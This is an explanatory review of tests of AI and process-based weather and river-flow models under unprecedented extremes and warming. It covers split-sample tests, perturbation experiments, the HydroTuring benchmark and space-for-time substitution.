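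The newest AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every ECMWF forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

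Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the ranking, but all the models did worse against them. About half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than anything in ECMWF's. Part of the gap arises because a grid cell averages temperature over an area, while a station measures it at a single point.

Van Velthoven's group tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that they predicted record heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble at nearly every lead time. For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, though only 28 cases remained at the most extreme threshold. In two-day forecasts at that threshold, three of the four AI models did worse than ECMWF's on the cases that occurred, but scored better overall because they gave fewer false alarms. The results for wind were mixed.

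Zhang's finding does not hold for heat in the newer ensembles, at least in 2022, the only year tested. It is unsettled whether it holds for wind. Wessel and colleagues also consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast extreme rain beyond the historical record, which matters most for floods.

### The 2024 Dubai rainfall

One of the models in Zhang's test had already forecast an unprecedented storm well. In 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviews work by Sun and colleagues, who found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast the storm up to eight days ahead. They attribute this to "translocation", meaning that a model trained on the whole globe can apply what it learned from similar storms elsewhere to a place where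 such a storm is new.

Many local heat records may also have precedents elsewhere in a model's training data. London reached 40 °C in July 2022, a temperature that is familiar in southern Spain. A test based on local records therefore mixes events that are new to one place with events that are new to the model, and only the second kind shows whether the model can predict events beyond its training data. Training examples clearly matter, since FourCastNet, another AI weather model cited by Zhang and colleagues, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included the strongest storms.

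An LSTM that trains on many rivers can borrow in the same way, but only up to its ceiling.

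## Testing a model on the warmest years already observed

Many records already contain a cooler period followed by a warmer one, so a modeller can train a river model on the cool years alone and see how well it predicts the warm years. This tests the model in warmer conditions without waiting to observe the flows of 2060.

### The differential split-sample test

This procedure is a differential split-sample test. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) made it part of a wider scheme based on the principle that a model should be tested in conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use. A model for a new climate therefore needs a test across periods with contrasting climates, a model for ungauged rivers needs a test on rivers left out of the fitting, and a model for ungauged rivers in a new climate needs both tests at once.

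The test has four steps:

1. Choose a climate variable, such as temperature or rainfall, and find two periods in the record that differ strongly in it.
2. Fit the model on one period only.
3. Score it on the other period, and also on unseen data from the climate it was fitted to.
4. Report both scores and the change between them.

The change in a model's score between the two periods can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.70 is still more accurate than one that scores 0.50 in both periods. The fall is a sign that its accuracy may drop further if the climate keeps moving in the same direction.

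NSE can change even when the size of a model's errors doesn't, because it is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. If the mean squared error is 4 in both periods but the variance falls from 20 in the first to 10 in the second, the NSE drops from 0.80 to 0.60.

Klemeš regarded even a complete success as a necessary condition for trusting a model, and not a sufficient one.

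### Why an ordinary split can hide the problem

Modellers routinely set aside some data for testing. If they pick the years at random, hot recent years end up in both the training and test data, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts a climate outside its training data.

Cross-validation, in which each part of the record takes a turn as the test data, has a similar weakness. *RiverFormer* (2026), which presents a river forecasting model, notes that the training data for an early test year may include later years. The model may then have learned from changes in climate, land use or dams that had not yet happened in the test year. The paper therefore tests the model only on dates after the training data ends.

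Some splits deliberately give the training and test sets a similar range of conditions. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) ranks the years of a 20-year record by flow, puts the wettest and driest in the training set and the next most extreme pair in the test set, and keeps alternating towards the middle of the ranking. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but no test year can be wetter or drier than every training year.

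Training on early years and testing on later ones is more realistic, though the contrast between the two periods depends on how much the climate changed. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, trains on 1986–2010 and tests on 2011–2022, periods whose midpoints are only about 18 years apart. Its LSTM reaches an NSE of 0.64 in the later period, but that score alone does not show whether, or by how much, warming reduced the model's accuracy.

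### Three models on warmer Alpine rivers

Bohl and colleagues ran a differential split-sample test on 918 catchments. They trained an LSTM, HBV and a hybrid of the two on data from 1960–1990. They scored all three on 2000–2023, when the median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer, and on each catchment's five warmest years in that period, which were 2.0 °C warmer.

The team scored the LSTM and the hybrid only on rivers left out of training, even for 1960–1990. If the early scores came from training data, the models would seem to lose accuracy in any later period, warm or not. The team treated HBV the same way, running it with the constants of the ten most similar catchments and averaging the results. For comparison, they also fitted HBV to each river's own flow in 1960–1990.

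The median KGE fell for every model:

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years | Change to 2000–2023 | Change to warmest years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| HBV, borrowed constants | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| HBV, fitted to each river | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

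The last two columns give the median of the changes in individual catchments, which can differ slightly from the change in the median.

The LSTM's KGE was at first significantly higher than the hybrid's, but the difference was not statistically significant in either warm period. The LSTM's NSE remained higher throughout, at 0.75 against 0.71 in 2000–2023 and 0.74 against 0.68 in the warmest years. The accuracy of HBV with borrowed constants was about as stable as the hybrid's, but HBV was the least accurate model in every period, so its stability is a poor reason to choose it.

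The LSTM's KGE fell mainly because its predicted flows became too low and too even. Their mean went from 1% below the observed mean to 6% below, and their variability fell from 92% of the observed value to 85%. Their correlation with observed flow barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91, so the model still predicted rises and falls at the right times.

The next table gives the error on high-flow days, meaning the 1% of days with the most observed flow, and the change in mean flow since 1960–1990:

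| Model | High-flow error, 1960–1990 | High-flow error, 2000–2023 | High-flow error, warmest years | Change in mean flow, 2000–2023 | Change in mean flow, warmest years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | | | | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.2% | −13.8% | −13.3% | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −11.8% | −13.3% | −10.7% | −7.6% | −10.1% |
| HBV, borrowed constants | −17.7% | −18.5% | −16.4% | −5.0% | −7.4% |

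As with heat records, choosing days by their observed extremes makes any model's predictions look too low, so the change in the shortfall between periods is more informative than its size. The LSTM's shortfall grew by more than half, while the hybrid's stayed roughly the same.

The LSTM also exaggerated the drying, predicting that mean flow would fall by 8.5% after 2000, nearly twice the observed decline. For mean flow, the hybrid agreed well with observations mainly in the five warmest years. Over 2000–2023 as a whole, it overstated the decline almost as much as the LSTM did, although Bohl and colleagues describe it as agreeing well with the observed changes.

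Some kinds of prediction became worse, but all three models were slightly more accurate on the lowest flows of the year in 2000–2023 than in 1960–1990.

### Whether warming caused the losses

Two of the hybrid's HBV parameters vary daily, and the rest stay fixed within a period. The neural network estimated the fixed parameters separately for 1960–1990 and 2000–2023, so they could adjust to the new climate, while HBV alone had to keep its old ones. This advantage may partly explain the hybrid's stability. The network made these estimates from weather and catchment properties, without new flow data, so this was not retraining. Someone projecting future flows could do the same with weather from a climate model. Running the hybrid on the later years with its fixed parameters from 1960–1990 would show how much the adjustment helped.

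HBV fitted to each river lost about as much KGE as the LSTM. But HBV's score for 1960–1990 comes from the same flows that the team used to fit it, so some of its loss is the usual gap between fitted and unseen data. The similar losses are therefore weak evidence that built-in physics does little to keep a model accurate in warmer years.

A milder version of this problem may affect the LSTM. The team assigned catchments to groups at random, so many of the rivers left out of training probably had neighbours in the training data that had the same storms and dry summers in the same years. The training data contained no such neighbours for 2000–2023. A flexible model may benefit most from these neighbours. If so, part of the LSTM's loss came from moving to unfamiliar years and would have occurred without any warming. Withholding a few cool years from every catchment would separate the effect of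 unfamiliar years from the effect of warming.

The five warmest years in 2000–2023 offer a rough check, since they were about 0.6 °C warmer than the other years but come from the same period. The median loss grew by 0.01 for both the LSTM and the hybrid. If warmth were the main reason for the LSTM's larger loss, the gap between the two should have widened. This evidence is weak because the scores are rounded and each catchment contributes only five years, but it doesn't support extending the LSTM's decline in a straight line to 3 or 4 °C of warming.

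A change in the variance of observed flow is unlikely to explain the LSTM's drop in NSE, because it would lower the NSE of all the models, and the least accurate ones would drop the most. Between 1960–1990 and 2000–2023, the median change in NSE was −0.03 for the LSTM and zero for both the hybrid and HBV with borrowed constants.

### Catchments with a lot of snow

In catchments where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy, so the hybrid had no advantage in stability. The LSTM's larger overall loss therefore comes from catchments fed mainly by rain. In the snowy catchments, the LSTM remained the most accurate model in every period, with a median KGE of 0.70 in the five warmest years, against 0.65 for the hybrid and 0.49 for HBV with borrowed constants.

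The team also compared the snowpack in HBV and the hybrid with snow maps for 61 Swiss and Austrian catchments. Both models had too little snow, and the shortfall grew with warming:

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | −24% | −26% | −33% |
| HBV, borrowed constants | −22% | −27% | −37% |

They also produced too little flow during the melt season. One likely reason is that the gauges missed some snowfall, which these two models, unlike an LSTM, cannot correct for. The simple melt formula may also have contributed. Built-in physics helps only if the equations and input data are good enough, which was apparently not the case for Alpine snow.

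### Earlier tests across wet and dry periods

Process-based models had been through such tests long before LSTMs, with mixed results. *Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian, 2009) reports results for GR4J, a model with four constants, in 600 French catchments. Its median NSE, calculated on the square roots of the flows, was 0.80 in an ordinary split and 0.79 in a split between contrasting periods, but fell to 0.55 with constants from other catchments. In the Alpine results, too, borrowing constants lowered HBV's KGE by 0.15, far more than 1.4 °C of warming did.

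Rainfall caused more trouble in Australia. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, fitted three process-based models to every 10-year window in the records of 216 south-eastern catchments and tested each fit on every window that did not overlap with it. This produced up to 156 tests per catchment. They avoided the problem with NSE by measuring the loss as

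loss = (error of the transferred model / error of the same model fitted to the test period) − 1

A loss of 0.2 means that the error is 20% larger than if the model had been fitted to the test period itself. The typical loss was 18–20% even when the fitting and test periods had similar rainfall. When the fitting period was 15% wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. Models fitted in wet periods predicted too much flow in dry ones. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect on the loss, probably because rain limits river flow in this region much more than heat does.

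In a dry region, the driest years would be more demanding than the warmest, so a test on the warmest years could miss the main danger. Some of the Australian test periods also fall within the Millennium Drought, so the test cannot separate the damage caused by the new weather from the damage caused by the changed response.

*Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Bai, Liu and Xie, 2021) compared an LSTM with two process-based models in 278 basins. All three lost the most accuracy when they were fitted in a wet period and tested in a dry one. The LSTM's losses depended mainly on how different the two periods were, while those of the process-based models depended mainly on the climate of the test period. A longer training record improved the LSTM but made little difference to the others, so the LSTM was the better choice only where data were plentiful. Behfar, Booij and Nourani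 likewise found that process-based models did better than AI models across contrasting periods.

### What past warming cannot test

This test can only use climate change that has already happened. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, warn that past variations may be far smaller than the changes to come. A model that is reliable at 2 °C of warming may still fail at 4 °C, for instance when a catchment that used to store snow until May has almost none left.

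Even a 2 °C increase may be easier to handle than it seems for a model trained on hundreds of catchments, because a warm year in a high valley can resemble an ordinary year in a lower one. Only the warmest catchments in the training data have no warmer catchments to provide similar examples.

Over several decades, farmers also clear or abandon land, towns grow, agencies replace gauges and redraw rating curves, and the quality of rainfall data varies. The midpoints of the two main periods in the Alpine study are more than 36 years apart, and comparing a single pair of periods cannot separate the effects of warming from those of these other changes. This is partly why Coron and colleagues ran so many combinations.

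If a flood agency downloads a model whose training data already include the recent warm years, it must retrain the model from scratch to run the differential test. Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs only one simulation of at least 20 years. The user calculates the model's percentage error in mean flow for each year and looks for a correlation with that year's temperature or rainfall. If the error grows in warmer years, the model is probably unreliable in a warmer climate. On 21 French catchments, the method gave trends similar to those from the full set of split-sample tests.

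The check assumes that no single year had much influence on the fit. This is reasonable for a model with four constants, but a large LSTM can fit its training years closely enough to hide the trend, so the agency should use years or rivers that the model has not trained on. To test the model on more warming than has been observed, the agency would have to raise the model's input temperatures artificially, and it would have no measured flows to compare the results with.

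## Testing a model with altered weather inputs

A perturbation test checks whether a model responds to altered weather as physics requires. The modeller runs the model on recorded weather, runs it again with one input changed, and compares the flows. Baste's group ran a test of this kind for rain by feeding design storms to Swiss LSTMs. To test warming, modellers usually add a few degrees to every day's temperature and leave the rain unchanged. Without measured flows for comparison, the test can reveal an implausible response but can't show that a plausible one is correct.

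### What the water balance allows

Over many years, the amount of water stored in a catchment barely changes, so precipitation must equal evaporation plus flow. If precipitation is the same in both runs, then

change in flow = −(change in evaporation)

Warming sets rough upper and lower limits on the change in river flow. It raises evaporative demand, so flow should not increase, except where shrinking glaciers add meltwater to the river. Evaporation can't grow by more than evaporative demand does, so flow can't fall by more than the increase in demand.

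A catchment might receive 1,000 mm of rain a year, with 400 mm of flow and an evaporative demand of 800 mm. If 4 °C of warming raises the demand to 890 mm, flow can fall by at most 90 mm, to 310 mm. The real loss is probably smaller, because flow would fall that far only if the soil were wet enough all year to supply every extra millimetre. A model that predicts a rise to 420 mm or a fall to 290 mm in the warmer run is wrong, even if it reproduces the recorded flows almost perfectly.

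The limits still allow a wide range of responses, and most studies narrow it by comparing the model with process-based ones. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) warn that the expected response depends partly on expert judgement, which may be wrong. They therefore also compare versions of the same model trained on different data. If two versions fit the record equally well but respond to warming in opposite directions, at least one must be wrong, whatever the experts expected.

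### When warming raises the predicted flow

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, build on a 2022 experiment in which they trained an LSTM on 15 Californian catchments and warmed its inputs by 1 to 4 °C. On unseen years, the LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86, against 0.79 for the best of three process-based models. But in 6 of the 15 catchments, the LSTM converted a larger share of precipitation into flow when its inputs were warmed, whereas that share fell in every catchment in all three process-based models. On the Feather River, the process-based models predicted 16 to 26 mm less flow a year for each degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted slightly more.

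The pair had also run a differential split-sample test, training their LSTM on the 15 coldest years of the record and scoring it on the 10 warmest. Its average NSE was still 0.79. A model can therefore do well on the warmest years observed and still respond to further warming in the wrong direction.

The LSTM's predicted increase in total flow could be right, because runoff shifts from summer to winter, when less water evaporates. Wi and Steinschneider thought this unlikely because several studies of American rivers had linked warming to a falling share of precipitation reaching the river. They also found that a larger LSTM predicted increases even in places with hardly any snow, such as southern Arizona.

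That larger model, trained on 531 catchments across the United States, did better. It predicted an increase in only 27 of them, about 5%, all in the West. A few of these increases may be realistic because 17 of the 27 catchments had some permanent snow or ice, though ice covered more than 1% of the area in only nine. The result suggested that training on more varied catchments helps.

Reichert's group tested an LSTM and two process-based models on 12 American catchments where all three closely fitted the record. Four catchments were low and warm, four were very high, and four were in between. When the group raised rainfall by 10%, all three models predicted more flow, as expected. When they raised temperature by 1 °C, the process-based models predicted less flow in the low catchments, but the LSTM often predicted more, especially during floods.

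The LSTM had trained on 671 catchments. The group retrained it on 515, 361 and finally 211 of them, dropping the higher ones each time. When the model was trained on only the 211 lowest catchments, its predicted flow mostly fell with warming, as it should. Every version fitted the record very well, so the usual scores did not reveal that whether predicted flow rose or fell with warming depended on the choice of training catchments. Removing inputs such as elevation and average precipitation did not solve the problem.

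Snow is a likely reason, although the experiment doesn't prove it. In a high catchment, a warm day melts snow and raises flow. A network trained on many such catchments may apply that link between warmth and flow to places that have no snow.

*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* reports a similar error in many more catchments, based on a study of 672 in the United States and Canada. The researchers measured how an LSTM's predicted flow changed in the days after a brief change in one input. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even when no rain fell. In snowy regions, the LSTM's predictions responded to evaporative demand as if it caused snowmelt. The study included only catchments where the LSTM predicted flow well. However, a model that makes this mistake for a few days during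 a warm spell could still predict less flow over the year in a warmer climate.

### When warming removes too much water

Wi and Steinschneider found the opposite error in their 2024 study. They trained LSTMs and calibrated three process-based models, including HBV, for 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, then added 4 °C to the input temperatures. This time they examined the size of the response as well as its direction.

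Every Great Lakes model received a daily figure for evaporative demand, which the pair calculated in two ways. The Hamon formula uses only temperature and day length. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available at the ground, most of which comes from sunshine. In the recorded climate the two give very similar results, because warm days tend to be sunny. If the temperature rises while sunshine stays the same, the Hamon figure increases much more. Earlier research found that formulas based on temperature overstate the drying effect of warming. A model that has learned how evaporative demand affects water loss should therefore predict less loss under warming with Priestley–Taylor.

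The process-based models lost a median of 17–25% of flow when evaporative demand was estimated with the Hamon method, and 6–9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM lost about 20% with either, so it was responding to temperature itself and made little use of the evaporative demand estimate. This problem did not show in its accuracy on catchments left out of training, where its median KGE was above 0.71, compared with 0.54–0.58 for process-based models using constants borrowed from other catchments.

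One possible explanation was that the Great Lakes region has no catchments warm enough to learn from. To check this, Wi and Steinschneider ran the national LSTM from their earlier work on 29 catchments in the region. That model had been trained on data from much warmer places and took sunshine and humidity as direct inputs. Its predicted flow fell even more, by about 25%. The model had seemed mostly sound in the earlier experiment, but that experiment checked only whether flow went up or down.

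The cause became clearer when the pair compared the 531 national catchments with one another. They took every pair with almost the same average precipitation and looked at how the two differed:

| | Catchment that is 4 °C warmer than another | Same catchment after 4 °C of warming, sunshine unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunshine | about 9% more | no change |
| Evaporative demand | about 20% higher | 9–14% higher |
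| Flow | about 20% lower | not observed |

The change that the national LSTM predicts for a warmer Great Lakes region is close to the observed difference between a cool catchment and a warm one. But part of that difference comes from the extra sunshine in warmer places, which a warming climate does not necessarily bring. Sunshine and temperature are also correlated from day to day (median 0.85), so the training data contained little information for separating their effects. This is a general weakness of space-for-time substitution, which uses places that already have a certain climate as a guide to a place that will have it later.

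Wi and Steinschneider caution that adding 4 °C without changing sunshine, humidity or wind creates combinations of weather that were rare in training, and any network may behave oddly on those. They recommend further tests with climate-model output, in which the variables change together realistically. Unrealistic inputs are probably not the whole explanation, though, because the Alpine LSTM also exaggerated the drying when it ran on real weather. Wi and Steinschneider also largely removed the excess loss by using a network that had to conserve water and could not evaporate more than the demand.

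### Whether process-based models are a fair yardstick

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) view LSTMs much more favourably in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*. They modelled 148 catchments in north-eastern North America with four process-based models and two LSTMs. They trained the regional LSTM on those catchments alone, and the continental one on those and 1,000 more. Many of the additional catchments are in the southern United States, and some of these are warmer now than the study region is likely to be by the end of the century.

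On five unseen years, the median NSE was 0.76 for the continental LSTM, 0.71 for the regional one and 0.63 for the best process-based model. The team then raised the input temperatures by 3 and 6 °C and, in separate runs, raised and lowered precipitation by 20%. With 20% more precipitation, flow rose by 31% in the continental LSTM and by 31–36% in the process-based models. With warming, annual flow changed more in the regional LSTM than in any process-based model, and less in the continental LSTM.

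Martel and colleagues also ran all six models on projections from 22 climate models. The six models predicted similar changes in annual flow, but the LSTMs predicted a much larger drop in autumn flow. They favour the continental LSTM because it was the most accurate on past data, was trained on catchments that already have the expected climate, and did better in a comparison using analogue catchments. They are less confident about extreme events.

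These results conflict less with the Great Lakes study than they seem to. All four of Martel's process-based models calculate evaporative demand from air temperature, as the Hamon formula does. The Great Lakes LSTM also looked normal when the process-based models used Hamon, because they lost just as much water as it did. An LSTM that agrees with such models may therefore share their error. Martel's LSTMs also received only temperature, rain and snow, so their inputs did not distinguish a hotter day from a sunnier one. The 1,000 extra catchments may not help, since warmer places also tend to be sunnier.

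Martel's team is right to question whether process-based models are a good benchmark. In the Great Lakes study, changing the evaporation formula shifted these models' predicted losses by more than 10 percentage points, about the same as the gap between them and the LSTM. With the Priestley–Taylor formula, HBV and one other process-based model mostly predicted higher low flows after warming, while the third predicted lower ones. Reichert and colleagues add that the people who build process-based models also specify the expected response, so the models and the expectation may share the same mistakes. The constants in these models also stay fixed, although several degrees of warming could change a catchment's soil and vegetation. An LSTM might in principle learn such effects from other catchments.

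The best evidence against the LSTMs is therefore the evidence that doesn't rely on a process-based model. The sign of one LSTM's response depended on which catchments it had trained on, and another predicted the same loss of flow whether evaporative demand rose a little or a lot. We can't tell from either finding how much flow the Great Lakes rivers would lose. The 6–9% loss is more plausible than 20–25%, but it comes from three models with similar structures and the same inputs.

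### HydroTuring, a standard set of tests

Until recently, each research group designed its own perturbation tests. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 tests of whether a model respects the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, and ran them on 32 models. The work was motivated by a simple experiment that fitted two bucket models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water reached an NSE of 0.97, but the other still reached 0.93 even though it left 15% of its water unaccounted for.

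The tests run on an invented catchment with computer-generated weather, so developers can't tune a model to known cases. To check the tests, Li's group built 18 models that obey the relevant law exactly and 59 with a deliberate fault. The group kept a test only if the correct models passed it and the faulty ones failed it.

Learned models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and process-based models passed 76%. We can infer little about LSTMs from this similarity, because five of the seven learned models are snapshots of a single mass-conserving network at different stages of training. Another is a hybrid built around HBV, and only one is a plain LSTM. The process-based models also had weaknesses. Most of those tested, for example, did not withdraw water for irrigation when instructed to.

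The LSTM is a published flood-forecasting model from the same line as one that produces global flood forecasts. It reports only flow, so 26 of the 37 tests did not apply to it. It passed 5 of the remaining 11 and failed 6:

| Change to the inputs | Requirement | LSTM's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Flow changes by at least 0.10 mm for each millimetre of change in evaporative demand | 0.088 mm |
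| Largest storm made up to ten times larger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
| No rain for two years | Flow keeps declining | Stays near 0.3 mm a day |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total flow changes by no more than 5% of the rain | Falls by 8.4% of the rain |
| One storm of 120 mm added | Flow is never lower afterwards than without the storm | Up to 0.18 mm a day lower |
| Same weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Total flow differs by no more than 10% of precipitation | Differs by 74% |

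The last failure matters only to someone who feeds the LSTM hourly data, because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treats each hourly rate as a daily amount. The weak response to a larger storm is more serious for flood warnings, and it resembles the flattening that Baste's group found in Swiss catchments. The LSTM passed other tests. It produced more flow from the same storm when the ground was already wet, and it did not respond to a storm before the rain fell.

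The LSTM's response to warming had the right direction on all five generated weather series but was too weak on three. In the case shown in the table, 100 mm of extra evaporative demand reduced flow by 8.8 mm, a ratio of 0.088, compared with 20 mm in a bucket model that conserves water exactly. The LSTM narrowly missed the minimum ratio of 0.10, which is a convention. Because the test sets only a minimum, a model that loses too much water, as the Great Lakes LSTM does, could pass.

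The test conditions may explain part of the weakness. The tests provide only a few inputs, so Li's group had to derive several others that the LSTM needs, such as air pressure, and filled in some catchment properties with the average from its training data. The model therefore ran on artificial inputs for a roughly average catchment, unlike the forecasting system that its developers operate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model is violating physics or reacting to unfamiliar data. In an early run of the hybrid, filling in one missing property differently reduced the variability of its predicted flow from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two results.

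Fixed climate descriptors, such as a catchment's average temperature and dryness, cause a related difficulty. If a modeller warms only the daily weather, these inputs still describe a cooler climate. When Li's group updated them to match the warmer weather, the flood-forecasting LSTM responded more strongly, so part of its sensitivity to climate depended on the descriptors. Updating them isn't always an improvement, though. In the Great Lakes study, it made the regional networks predict more flow after warming in 15–40% of catchments, depending on the network and the evaporation formula, while the national LSTM remained stable.

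A flood agency can avoid some of these problems by running the warming test on its own catchments with the inputs it normally uses, once with the old descriptors and once with updated ones. If flow rises in one run and falls in the other, the agency should not use the model to project flow in a warmer climate, however well it predicts the flows on record.

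## Choosing a starting model: data from many places or built-in physics

An agency that wants to adapt a river model with a few local observations must first choose a starting model, which is the trained model before any local adaptation. A few weeks or years of flow data can correct only part of the model's behaviour and contain little information about weather that has not yet occurred, so the agency depends on the starting model for the rest. Developers have tried to prepare starting models for a new climate by training them on data from many places, building in physical laws, and using inputs whose range changes little as the climate warms.

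### Warm places as a guide to a warmer future

An LSTM trained on thousands of catchments uses space-for-time substitution without anyone programming it to. If a valley in Bavaria warms, the network can apply what it learned from warmer valleys in Italy.

Singh, Wagener and colleagues (2011), in *A trading-space-for-time approach*, worked the idea out for a process-based model. They argued that predicting flow in a changed climate resembles predicting flow on a river without a gauge, because in both cases the modeller has no flow data for the conditions of interest. (Peel and Blöschl discussed the same similarity that year.)

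From the records of 394 US catchments, Singh's group related the share of precipitation that evaporates to the aridity index, which is evaporative demand divided by precipitation. The best-fitting curve was

evaporation / precipitation = 1.07 − 1.34 × exp(−demand / precipitation)

The curve explains 69% of the variation between catchments. For a catchment with 1,000 mm of precipitation and 1,000 mm of evaporative demand, it gives 577 mm of evaporation and 423 mm of flow. If warming raises demand to 1,100 mm, flow falls by 47 mm to 376 mm. The group then tried 10,000 random sets of constants in a process-based model and gave the most weight to those that reproduced the share of flow expected in the new climate.

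They tested the method on five catchments in four periods between 1948 and 1996, against constants chosen for the climate of 1958–1968. The errors below are fractions of the 1958–1968 flow:

| Change in flow since 1958–1968 | Error with constants for the old climate | Error with constants for the new climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 25% | 0.127 | 0.136 |
| 25–50% | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| More than 50% | 0.187 | 0.070 |

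Adjusting the constants helped only where flow had changed a lot. This evidence is thin because the overall averages imply that only about two of the 20 cases belong in the last row. Average temperature stayed within 0.86 °C of the 1958–1968 average, while precipitation ranged from 10% lower to 23% higher, so the test mainly covers wetter and drier decades rather than warmer ones.

### Whether the future climate exists somewhere today

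The substitution works only if some place already has the catchment's future climate, and no such place exists for the hottest catchments. Elsewhere, a place with the same temperature may still have a different climate. A catchment at 60° north that becomes as warm as one at 45° north will still have midwinter days of about six hours instead of nearly nine. The LSTM that removed too much water from the Great Lakes catchments probably made this kind of error by treating heat as if it always came with extra sunshine.

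Carbon dioxide is a harder case because its concentration, unlike temperature, is nearly the same everywhere. Comparing hot and cold catchments, however many are included, therefore provides no information about how plants will use water when the air contains more carbon dioxide.

The recorded properties of each catchment must also capture whatever makes it respond differently from others. According to *A Data Scientist's Guide to Streamflow Prediction* (2020), good results are much easier to achieve in new years than in new places, because the geology and terrain of another basin can completely change the relationship between weather and flow. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, tested a process-based model on 68 US basins left out of training. A neural network had derived the model's constants from catchment properties. In nine of the basins, the model did worse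 than a constant forecast of average flow. Typically only 10% of the precipitation in these nine basins reached the gauge, compared with 18% in the training basins with the most similar properties, a difference that the recorded properties did not capture.

Another obstacle is that soils and vegetation adjust slowly to a new climate. In places that are warm today, they have had centuries or longer to do so. A catchment that warms by 3 °C in 60 years keeps most of its old soil and, for a while, its old forest. Singh's group left open how long a new climate must last before a catchment responds like one that has always had it.

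Some adjustment may be fast. Singh and colleagues cite work by Merz and colleagues, who refitted HBV to successive periods between 1976 and 2006, while temperature rose by about 2 °C. The best-fitting soil storage grew from 150 to 250 mm. Merz's group thought this was because drier soils had more room for water, but a fitted constant can also change to compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

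### Whether one catchment over time behaves like many across space

The curve that Singh's group fitted is a version of the Budyko curve, named after the climatologist Mikhail Budyko. It describes how the share of precipitation that evaporates differs between dry and wet catchments. Many hydrologists also treat it as the path that a single catchment follows as its climate gets drier.

In *Space-time asymmetry undermines water yield assessment*, Berghuijs and Woods (2016) tested this on 420 US catchments. They calculated how strongly the share of precipitation that becomes flow depends on how wet the climate is, first with a formula based on differences between catchments and then from each catchment's own wet and dry years. The two estimates were correlated (R² of 0.50) but differed by 27.9% on average. In the example above, an error of that size would mean a true loss of about 34 or 60 mm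 instead of 47. The differences also followed regional patterns, so averaging over neighbouring rivers would not remove them.

However, year-to-year changes are an imperfect guide to lasting ones, because groundwater and forests respond slowly. Berghuijs and Woods got similar results with five-year averages, but even five years is a short time for vegetation and soil to adjust. Their comparison shows that the two sensitivities differ, but not which is closer to the effect of permanent warming.

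*Theoretical and empirical evidence against the Budyko catchment trajectory conjecture* (Reaver, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) found that 728 British and American catchments rarely moved along Budyko curves as their climate varied. Modellers often add a constant to the curve to represent each catchment's landscape, but Reaver's group found that the constant's value did not carry over to other catchments, or even to other periods in the same catchment. They still accept the curve as a description of many catchments together.

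Ibrahim, Coenders-Gerrits and colleagues (2025) consider the problem smaller. In *Catchments do not strictly follow Budyko curves over multiple decades*, they call deviations from Budyko curves minor and predictable. But Jaramillo, Piemontese and colleagues (2022) expect fewer basins to follow their curves as the world warms.

This dispute affects LSTMs only indirectly. An LSTM does not follow a single curve, and it learns from each river's wet and dry spells as well as from differences between rivers. Those spells are good evidence of how a catchment responds to a storm or a dry summer. The network has to learn the slow effect of several degrees of warming on average flow mostly from differences between places, so training on many places is least dependable for predicting that effect.

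### How a hybrid model combines a network with stores of water

Built-in physics limits what a model can do in weather it has never encountered. A widely used hybrid, δHBV, keeps HBV's stores of snow, soil water and groundwater and uses a neural network to set the constants. (The δ stands for "differentiable".) Training has four steps:

1. The network takes the weather and the catchment's properties and produces HBV's constants, such as the amount of snow that melts per degree.
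2. HBV runs with these constants and calculates the flow.
3. The training program compares this flow with the measured flow and calculates how a small change in each network weight would alter the error.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error across all the training catchments.

The third step requires equations through which the program can trace the effect of a small change:

effect of a weight on the error = (effect of the weight on a constant) × (effect of the constant on flow) × (effect of flow on the error)

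The network can be trained without knowing the true constants in advance. If the predicted April flow is too low and a higher melt constant would raise it, training adjusts the network to give higher melt constants to catchments of that type.

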